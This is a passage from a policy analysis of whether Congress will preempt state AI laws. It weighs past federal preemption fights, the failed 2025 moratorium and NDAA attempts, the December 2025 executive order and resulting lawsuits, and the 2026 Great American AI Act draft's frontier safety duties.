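A bill almost certainly needs votes from both parties because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But united Republicans need only seven more senators, so a bill can reach 60 votes even if most Democrats oppose it.

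Democrats' resistance to federal laws that bar stricter state rules seems to depend on what they get in return. House Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee voted almost unanimously for the 2022 privacy bill, which would have overridden much of state law, but none has sponsored the weaker 2026 bill. On AI, some Democrats reject preemption outright. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026) reports that Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina has denounced "any and all efforts" to override the states. But Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, co-wrote the Great American AI Act, which would ban state laws about model development for three years. A House Democratic commission on AI, which Foushee co-chairs, replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption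 requires compromise but that compromise may not be enough.

The claim about industry is the weakest of the three. Congress passed the laws on genetic discrimination and intimate images without ceilings on state law, so companies can't always block bills that leave state law alone. Companies also disagree about preemption. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and other AI investors and companies, began a $10 million campaign for federal preemption in late 2025. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, has argued that courts should read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in favor of the states. But neither the genetic discrimination law nor the intimate images law imposed heavy costs on a rich industry, and companies would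 presumably fight harder against a bill that did.

Even if all three premises were true of the current bills, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Negotiators can change how strict the federal rules are, which state laws survive and how long the override lasts, and some members will change their votes in response. The argument holds only if the people who reject a ceiling would reject it whatever the other terms. A few members of Congress seem to hold that view, but past votes suggest that most don't.

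### The argument that state laws bring federal ones

The optimistic argument is that companies that would prefer no regulation lose that option once a state regulates them. They then have to choose between a growing number of state rules and one federal rule, so they may start lobbying for a federal law they used to oppose, provided that it overrides state rules.

In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian used this reasoning to explain the first major federal air pollution laws. They argued that carmakers and soft coal producers had sought uniform federal standards to replace increasingly strict and inconsistent state laws.

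Industry pressure for preemption can grow when more states consider regulating. In a 2018 BloombergQuint interview, *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment*, the political scientist David Vogel says that carmakers tolerated California's early emission standards because they were mild and no other state had them. When New York began to consider its own, the industry "panicked" and asked Congress for federal standards that no state could exceed. The House agreed in 1967. Robert Kennedy, then a senator from New York, advised California's senators to present the matter as one of states' rights, and the Senate insisted on protecting California. The final law barred the other 49 states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California seek a waiver to go further.

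In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, called this account "defensive preemption theory" and applied it to climate change. They added that state laws can also lead supporters of regulation to turn to Congress. Environmentalists found state action on greenhouse gases inadequate, while power companies and carmakers found it costly and inconsistent, so both groups wanted a federal law. They called this convergence "the regulatory sweet spot" and expected Congress to soon pass a cap-and-trade law, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit.

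Congress never passed a cap-and-trade law for greenhouse gases. The House approved a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have suspended the states' own trading programs for six years, which is the kind of concession to industry that the theory predicts. State laws had helped put a federal bill on the agenda, but too few coal-state and Republican senators supported it.

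In *Against Preemption*, Hills (2007) makes a claim only about what reaches Congress's agenda, and the climate failure is weaker evidence against that claim. Hills, a law professor, argues that Congress usually avoids divisive subjects but takes them up when state laws burden companies, because the companies ask Congress to override those laws. He thinks businesses have more consistent reasons to seek preemption than its opponents have to resist it, and that opponents tend to fight in public instead of through congressional procedure. He therefore wants courts to presume that state law survives unless Congress clearly overrides it, so that companies would have to bring the dispute to Congress, where the public could watch it.

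If Hills is right, a moratorium that suspended state AI laws without replacing them would leave companies little reason to support federal rules afterward, because they would already have what they want.

Johnston (2014) offers a rival explanation for the environmental laws in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*. Johnston argues that older, heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation and gained an advantage when federal minimum standards bound their less developed competitors. On this account, some of the demand for federal law came from states that wanted those standards. Both explanations could be partly true, and we can't tell from the laws' passage how much each contributed.

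### The food-labeling law of 2016

Among recent cases, the 2016 law on labeling genetically engineered food best fits the optimistic theory. In 2014 Vermont became the first state to pass a labeling requirement that would take effect regardless of what other states did. Connecticut and Maine had also passed laws, but theirs would take effect only after several nearby states passed similar ones. Voters in California, Colorado and Washington had rejected similar measures. The national food industry therefore faced one binding deadline, 1 July 2016, in a state with about 625,000 people.

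Food companies feared that more states would require different labels, which would complicate national supply chains. They first asked Congress to override state laws while requiring very little of companies in return. In July 2015 the House passed a bill that would have created a voluntary federal labeling program and barred state requirements. The vote was 275–150, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2015), and only 45 Democrats voted for it. In March 2016 a similar Senate bill got 48 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed.

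That month General Mills and several other large manufacturers announced that they would label their products nationwide, since separate packaging for Vermont was impractical. This made a mandatory federal label a much smaller concession. On 23 June the Republican chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee and its senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, proposed a compromise that kept the override of state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016), manufacturers would have to disclose bioengineered ingredients, but could do so with text, a symbol or a link that shoppers scan with a phone.

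The Senate passed the compromise 63–30 on 7 July, six days after Vermont's law took effect, and the House passed it 306–117 a week later. About 100 House Democrats voted for it, but the compromise lost some Republican votes. Arnold & Porter's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law Preempted, Only Two Weeks After Going Into Effect* (2016) counts 36 Republicans among the opponents, up from 12 the year before.

Both versions of the bill preempted state law, so preemption can't explain why one failed and the other passed. The obvious explanation is that the version that passed had a stricter federal rule. But Vermont's deadline also arrived between the two Senate votes, and it may have persuaded some senators who by then would have accepted almost any federal rule. We can't tell from this episode how much of the shift came from the stricter rule and how much from the deadline.

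The U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) restricts states unusually strictly. States may not require any disclosure that is "not identical" to the federal one, and a separate clause bars them from requiring labels about genetic engineering on any food or seed, including restaurant food that the federal standard exempts. The act preserves remedies under state and federal law, but it does not let the Agriculture Department recall unlabeled food, and critics complained that it set no penalties for violations.

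Supporters of labeling also had to wait more than five years for a mandatory label to replace Vermont's. The act overrode state labeling laws, including Vermont's four-week-old requirement, when President Obama signed it on 29 July, but it gave the department two years to write the federal standard. The department finished in December 2018 and gave companies until January 2022 to comply. A federal AI statute that replaces state laws with rules an agency has yet to write would probably leave a similar gap, unless it keeps state law in force until the federal rules begin.

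### Bills that failed with and without a ceiling

Four prominent bills show that a ceiling can't be the only thing that stops legislation.

| Bill | Effect on stricter state rules | Furthest stage in that Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2009–2010 | State trading programs suspended for six years | House passed it |
| Driverless cars, 2017–2018 | Barred for vehicle design and performance | House passed it |
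| Platform antitrust, 2021–2022 | Largely unaffected | Committees approved it in both chambers |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2023–2024 | Stay in force | Senate passed it |

The failures are familiar ones, so the even split between bills with and without an override says nothing about how often either kind fails.

#### Driverless cars

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote, after its committee approved it 54–0. The bill would have stopped states from regulating how automated vehicles are designed or perform, while letting them keep control of traffic law, licensing and insurance. A Senate committee approved a companion bill the next month. Several Democratic senators then blocked quick passage. They objected to overriding state law before federal safety standards were in place, to safety requirements they considered weak, and to contracts that could force injured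 passengers into private arbitration. Supporters tried to attach the bill to other legislation in late 2018 and failed.

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, tried again in 2026 with a bill that would let a manufacturer write a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is safe, and certify it without outside approval. States could then no longer regulate the vehicle's automated driving system, though they might keep some power over vehicles already in use. A House subcommittee approved the bill 12–11 on 10 February. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Members who voted against the bill worried about preemption and about how little data companies would have to report, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group that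 includes Waymo supported the bill and unions opposed it.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) records that the full committee approved a car-safety bill 48–1 in May. The bill left out any major provisions on driverless cars. The next day, a different committee approved rules for driverless trucks 62–2 as part of a five-year highway bill. The rules confirmed that existing federal preemption of state truck-safety law also covers automated trucks.

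The gap between the 12–11 and 62–2 votes is hard to explain by preemption alone. Under the truck rules, manufacturers would also have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). A human operator would have to be on board when the truck carried hazardous materials or mainly children, and remote drivers would need the proper licenses and have to work from inside the United States. Unions had wanted protections of this kind. The truck rules also took less power from the states, because federal law already limited what states could do. In addition, the bill included $580 billion for roads and transit, which few members want to vote against.

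Neither set of rules looks likely to pass soon. Congress extended current highway programs only to 11 December, according to *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* (Obando, 2026). After the November elections, Davis (2026) was already arguing in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* over whether next year's long-term bill should start from this year's.

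#### Children's online safety

The Kids Online Safety Act would require social media companies to take reasonable care that their designs don't cause certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, in a package with new privacy rules for children. The text expressly let states adopt stronger protections for minors.

A House committee approved an altered version in September, but Republican leaders never scheduled a floor vote. Speaker Mike Johnson was concerned about free speech, and some conservatives feared that regulators would use the law to suppress their views. Meta and several trade associations lobbied against the bill, though Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed it. The bill would have let states pass stricter laws, and it won 91 votes in the Senate but failed mostly over issues other than preemption.

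Preemption became a central dispute the following year. In December 2025 House Republicans advanced their own Kids Online Safety Act, which would have broadly overridden state law. A subcommittee approved it 13–10 and a companion privacy bill 14–10. Democrats objected that the preemption clauses would "wipe out" stronger state laws, as Lau and colleagues report.

The ceiling probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the 91–3 and 13–10 votes. The House text had also dropped the general duty of care that was the core of the Senate bill, and a subcommittee isn't representative of the Senate. The same subcommittee approved 16 narrower bills on children's safety by voice vote, which suggests that the bill's breadth was also a problem. Still, Democrats made the same complaint about this bill as they did about the 2026 privacy bill, that the new federal rules were weaker than the state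 laws they would replace.

#### Platform antitrust

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platforms. Amazon, for example, could not have unfairly ranked its own brands above other sellers' goods. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 24–20 in June 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version 16–6 in January 2022. The Senate committee also approved a bill on app stores 20–2. Federal and state antitrust laws have long operated side by side, and preemption was never a major issue in the debate.

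Neither bill reached the floor. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta opposed both bills, and industry groups paid for a large advertising campaign against them. Some Democrats worried that the first bill would make platforms reluctant to remove hateful posts. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, did not schedule a vote, although the sponsors insisted that they had 60 supporters. In December 2022 Congress passed two modest antitrust measures as part of a spending bill. One raised filing fees for large mergers, and the other made it harder for companies to move antitrust suits brought by state attorneys general to a different federal court.

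The antitrust failure suggests that dropping preemption may not be enough to get a frontier-AI bill passed. A bill that imposes costly duties on a few very rich companies can attract enough opposition to fail even without a dispute over state law.

### Lawsuits, leaders and committees

Some of the other causes, such as disputes over private lawsuits, are hard to separate from preemption. In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Carney (2026) blames lawyers who profit from car accidents for holding back safer vehicles. Trial lawyers did press senators over arbitration in 2018. But a federal ceiling can also bar injury suits under state law, and lawyers and consumer groups then oppose it for the same reason they want a private right of action. A narrow AI bill might avoid this problem, because New York's and Illinois's frontier laws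 don't let individuals sue and a federal preemption clause could leave ordinary injury law alone.

Party leaders' control of the calendar stopped the 2022 privacy bill, the antitrust bills and the Kids Online Safety Act. Floor time is scarce. In April 2024, Roll Call's *Congress' tech plate is full, with little time at the table* counted fewer than 50 days before that year's election when both chambers planned to meet. But leaders find time for bills they want, so when a bill gets no vote, there is often another reason. Nancy Pelosi held back the privacy bill largely because of its effect on California law, which a count of causes would miss if it listed only "no floor time". Schumer's decision on the antitrust bills had nothing to do with state law.

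Rivalry between committees is easier to see as a separate cause. The House committee that handles trucks on the road doesn't handle car design, so one group of members could agree on automated trucks while another was deadlocked over robotaxis. Split jurisdiction also slowed the data-breach bills, and AI falls under even more committees.

### Why the cases can't isolate the effect

Bills with ceilings could fail more often even if preemption had no effect on whether bills pass, because sponsors tend to put ceilings in their more ambitious bills.

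An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 40% of 100 narrow bills pass, and 10% of 100 ambitious ones. Sponsors put ceilings in 20 of the narrow bills and 80 of the ambitious ones. Eight bills of each kind then pass with a ceiling, or 16% of the 100 bills that have one. Of the 100 bills without ceilings, 32 narrow and two ambitious ones pass, or 34%. Bills without ceilings pass about twice as often, even though removing the ceilings would not have helped any bill pass. The gap is similar in size to the real one between bills with and without preemption in 1999–2000.

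The bias could also run the other way if sponsors include a ceiling only when industry has already promised support, which would make ceilings look more helpful than they are. State laws complicate things further because they make companies want a ceiling while giving members of Congress something at home to defend. Members' explanations for their votes aren't fully reliable, since defending one's state is a more respectable reason to oppose a bill than pleasing a donor.

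A clean test would compare the same bill, in the same Congress, with and without a preemption clause. None of these episodes is close enough to that. The federal food-labeling rule became stricter while the override stayed, but Vermont's deadline passed in between. The House version of the Kids Online Safety Act added an override but also dropped the bill's main duty.

### What the comparison supports

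The cases rule out the strongest claims on both sides. Ceilings don't always stop a bill, since Congress enacted one on food labels after a weaker bill with the same kind of override had failed. Bills without a ceiling can also fail, as the antitrust bills did. Conflicting state laws don't reliably lead to a federal one, since all 50 states adopted breach-notification laws before Congress passed one.

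Bills that bar stricter state rules seem to lose the most votes when their own rules are weaker than the state rules they would replace, and they seem easier to pass when opponents get new protections in return. The food-labeling votes, the driverless-truck rules and the contrast between the 2022 and 2026 privacy bills all fit this pattern. This is still a judgment from a handful of cases, and the climate bill fell short in the Senate despite offering a plausible trade.

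Deadlines probably matter too. Vermont's labeling law, California's spam ban and the expiry of the credit-reporting overrides each set a date after which delay would cost companies money. States passed privacy and breach laws over many years, and companies adapted to each one, so they never faced a single deadline for reaching a compromise.

Most duties under New York's and Illinois's frontier-AI laws also start on a set date, 1 January 2027. But these laws closely resemble the California law that developers have already followed for 11 months, and filing a second incident report costs much less than relabeling the country's groceries. The pressure on Congress is therefore likely to come more from companies' fear of stricter laws later than from the cost of complying with these.

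The success rate of bills with preemption clauses already reflects whatever harm the clause does to their chances. A forecast that starts from that rate and then lowers it because a new AI bill has such a clause would count that harm twice. Deleting the clause would not necessarily raise the bill's chances to the rate for bills without one, since many of those are uncontroversial and an AI bill with binding duties would not be.

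## Attaching AI preemption to must-pass bills

Sponsors of the food-labeling law got their override by accepting stricter federal rules. In 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws tried to avoid that concession by adding a ban on state rules to bills that Congress was going to pass anyway. After two attempts failed, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same state laws.

### Why these bans came without federal rules

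In Jones's *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA*, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, says supporters of preemption "always look to attach it to something that they know will pass". If the main bill already has the votes to pass, they don't have to win votes by offering safety duties or new consumer rights.

Procedure also makes federal rules harder to pass. The Byrd rule, which keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills, would probably exclude a duty to publish a safety plan, just as it would exclude a plain ban on state laws. A defense bill could include such a duty, but someone would first have to write it and find support. As of 2025, no committee had approved federal rules for frontier developers.

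Supporters argued that the ban was valuable by itself. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion through cheaper purchasing and higher tax revenue (S&P Global, 2025). The higher revenue depends on an AI productivity boom that state laws would otherwise slow, which was one of the main points in dispute.

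### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban in its part of the budget bill. The ban would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with AI, which loosely connected the ban to the budget.

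The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, without a separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, so its passage is weak evidence of how many House members wanted the moratorium.

#### The Senate version

Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money so that it could survive the Byrd rule. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the committee's 5 June text tied the ten-year ban to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states extend internet service to places without it. A state that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing its AI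 laws.

A condition on only the $500 million in new money would have been weak, because that is $10 million per state if divided evenly, and California would hardly have given up its AI laws for that. A condition on the roughly $42 billion that Congress had already given the program would have been much harder to refuse, and Democrats argued that the wording put those grants at risk too. The Senate parliamentarian wanted the text to make clear that it covered only the new money. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans still objected to the risk to internet grants, and that others thought their own states had valuable AI laws.

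State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

#### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was one of the moratorium's most prominent Senate opponents. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate singers' voices. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including those on children's safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But the exemption excluded laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics thought this condition could cancel much of the exemption, because a law that restricts AI usually burdens it in some way.

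Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday, 30 June. *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her statement to MeriTalk, in which she said that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. Her description of the children's bill was odd, since the version the Senate passed in 2024 let states go further. She was evidently willing to override state law once federal protections were in place.

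She then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment early on 1 July during a "vote-a-rama", a session in which senators vote on one amendment after another. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day, 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The president signed it on 4 July.

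### What the 99–1 vote measured

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the moratorium's supporters expected to lose, voting to keep it would have put them on record against their own states' laws without changing the outcome. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment to remove it.

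Removing the moratorium took a simple majority, so four Republicans were enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed it. Supporters gave up, which suggests they expected at least four defections, but we can't tell from the vote whether the real number was four or 40, or how the five-year version would have done. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn abandoned it.

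The lopsided count was still politically useful. When House leaders tried again that November, MacKenzie cited it in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the attempt.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2026

On 17 November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were looking for support to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense authorization, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The next evening, Trump asked Congress for a single federal standard and wrote, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". (NDAA is short for National Defense Authorization Act.)

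It was late to add a provision as contentious as preemption. Both chambers had passed their versions of the defense bill without it, and negotiators hoped to finish the joint text within days. House leaders had published no wording, as MacKenzie pointed out, so other members couldn't tell how long the ban would last or which state laws it would cover.

The proposal failed without a recorded vote. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called it "a poison pill". Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee and was helping to negotiate the bill, told Politico that the proposal had "kind of lost its momentum" and lacked support, according to The Daily Signal. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall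 in Congress* (2025).

Scalise also explained the difficulty in comments carried by PYMNTS, saying that the defense bill is one "you have to build a separate coalition on". Unlike the budget bill, it needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The day before Scalise gave up, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries told reporters that nobody had yet brought the idea to the leadership level. Representative Ted Lieu of California, another Democratic leader, told Jones that the White House and the tech industry were talking only to Republican leaders. If that was true, supporters had hardly begun to bargain with the Democrats whose votes they needed.

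Negotiators released the final text, more than 3,000 pages long, on 7 December. MeriTalk noted that it left out preemption but included major amendments on AI and cybersecurity. The president signed it on 18 December.

#### What the defense act did include on AI

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Most concern how the Defense Department buys and uses AI:

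- A committee of senior officials must prepare policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It received no dedicated staff or budget.
- A separate team must write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models by June 2027. The first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028.
- The department must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its own policy on autonomous weapons.
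- The department must develop security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors that develop or host AI for it.

The contractor standards come closest to imposing a duty on frontier developers, but they apply only to companies that sell to the department, so the act is not a frontier-AI statute. It does show that Congress can put AI rules in a defense bill when they concern defense. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, told Jones he saw no "nexus" between the bill and state AI laws.

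### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the next defense bill 44–12 after debating more than 900 amendments, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). In July, Basumallik and colleagues thought the bill could become the vehicle for a new preemption attempt, partly because few other large bills were likely to advance in an election year.

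The November elections may have made the defense bill a more attractive vehicle for preemption. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so Republican leaders won't manage another defense bill for at least two years. But this one still needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats who expect to write their own AI bill in a few weeks have little reason to concede much now.

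The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one called the Fix Our Forests Act, so negotiators clearly still accept bills unrelated to defense. No division is named for AI, though a short clause could fit in the last one, "Other Matters". No public campaign like Scalise's has come to light this year, so there is no known attempt to include in the count.

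### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, four days after negotiators left preemption out of the defense bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave federal officials several ways to pressure states over their AI laws.

- The attorney general had to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of 9 January, established it.
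- The Commerce Department had until 11 March to list "onerous" state AI laws and refer conflicts with federal policy to the task force.
- The Commerce Department also had to withhold some BEAD money from states with such laws. The order thus revived the funding threat that the Senate had removed in July, this time using money that Congress had already appropriated.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.
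- White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress, which led to the recommendations of March 2026.

#### Why an order can't replace a statute

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but it doesn't mention presidential orders. A president can order federal officials to act, but those officials can displace state law only with powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them. For example, an FCC rule can preempt state law only if Congress has given the FCC authority over the subject, and no statute clearly gives it authority over AI developers. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by S&P Global, wanted a unified standard but said that "only Congress can actually enact one".

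If the House's moratorium had become law, developers could have used it as a defense in any state from the first day. Under the order, the Commerce Department must first identify and refer a state law, then the Justice Department must sue, and then a judge must block the law, according to a legal analysis published by Mondaq. Companies must obey the law until that happens. The Justice Department must also show that each law it challenges is illegal, while Congress can preempt valid ones. A later president can also revoke the order unilaterally.

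#### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit under the new policy on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

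The Justice Department claimed that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The department didn't argue that federal AI policy overrode the law. The equal protection argument would be hard to use against California's frontier-AI law, which doesn't regulate decisions about individuals.

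No judge ruled on the claim before the law changed. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says xAI agreed to postpone its request for an injunction until the state finished writing its regulations, and the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI in the meantime. In May, Colorado's legislators replaced the law with a narrower one. The federal suit may have hurried them, since they introduced the new bill a week after the Justice Department intervened. But they had already postponed the old law once, and efforts to amend it again were under way before the suit.

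xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images of people from ordinary pictures. The state can seek $500,000 per violation. xAI relied on the First Amendment and asked for an emergency order three days before the law took effect on 1 August. The Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

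The judge denied that request and, on 4 September, also denied a longer injunction. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he mainly faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue and found no irreparable harm. He didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI has appealed. The ruling is a defeat for the company and the administration, but it is weak evidence of how courts will treat a challenge filed on time.

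#### Broadband money and agency action

*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, June 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the order's funding condition would affect BEAD grants, and that Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, had also objected to FCC preemption.

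In July the administration published a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Trump's order hasn't stopped states from passing new laws. Illinois enacted its frontier-AI law almost seven months after he signed the order.

### Two attempts, neither successful

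| Attempt | Override | Outcome for the override | Outcome for the main bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten-year moratorium, which the Senate made a condition of broadband money | Dead | Enacted stripped |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2026 | Ban on enforcing state AI laws; no official text | Dead | Enacted; neither chamber's version had contained the ban |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2027 | No known attempt | Not counted | Pending |

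The table omits the executive order because it isn't a bill. Labeling the 2026 defense act "enacted stripped" would be misleading because lawmakers never put a preemption clause in it. Even if the Senate's version of the moratorium had passed, it would have been hard to count as a success for preemption, because states could have refused the money and kept their laws.

Two failures are very little evidence about how well the strategy works. A strategy that succeeds half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and one that succeeds 70% of the time would do so 9% of the time. These figures hold only if the attempts were independent, but the same Congress considered both within six months, with many of the same supporters and opponents, so they are closer to one test than two.

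Earlier overrides also became law inside larger bills. The internet tax moratorium passed as part of a 1998 appropriations act, but both chambers had already approved versions of it, the Senate by 96 votes to 2. Congress used the larger bill to quickly enact a proposal that already had wide support. In 2025, supporters of AI preemption wanted to use a larger bill to gain votes that their proposal lacked on its own.

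## Trading preemption for federal rules on frontier AI

In 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws looked for a bill they could attach the override to without offering federal rules in return. In 2026, some of them proposed a trade in which frontier developers would accept federal safety duties and states would lose the power to set stricter ones. As the year went on, the proposals placed heavier duties on developers and fewer limits on states. By early December, the three leading bills left stricter state laws in force.

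### From the March framework to a bipartisan draft

The December 2025 executive order directed White House advisers to draft legislation, and in March 2026 they published a National AI Policy Framework. They asked Congress to override state AI laws that unduly burden developers and advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The order had directed them to exempt state laws on child safety and states' own use of AI, so their proposal was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But frontier developers would have gained relief from state law while taking on almost no federal duties.

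Opponents didn't offer a trade either. About a week later, Democratic Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy introduced the GUARDRAILS Act. According to Murphy's office, the bill would block the December order so that states could regulate AI without losing federal money.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to attack computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the mood in Washington quickly changed afterward, with senior officials even considering mandatory approval of new models. Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to co-sponsor a bill overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos had motivated her.

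### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in early June. It had 45 sections, many of them on subjects such as schools, job training and research. The frontier provisions borrowed heavily from California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they included these duties:

- Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year.
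- Frontier developers would publish a report on each new frontier model when they released it.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- The developers above $500 million would hire a licensed outside auditor within a year of enactment, and again every six months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would license the auditors. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

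In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines development as what a developer does before releasing a model, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The clause exempted generally applicable laws, court-made remedies and rules on what happens after release.

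The clause and the section on audits would both have expired after three years. If the draft had become law on 1 July 2026, the first audits would have been due by July 2027, and each company would have had about four before the requirement expired in July 2029.

#### Which state laws the draft would have displaced

The clause's obvious targets were the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override such laws, but that is hard to reconcile with the clause's wording, and both the Future of Privacy Forum and Bullock read the clause as overriding them.

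Bullock thinks the clause would have reached much further. He expected courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever its drafters called it. California once banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, though federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state rule on selling chatbots would count as a rule on development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

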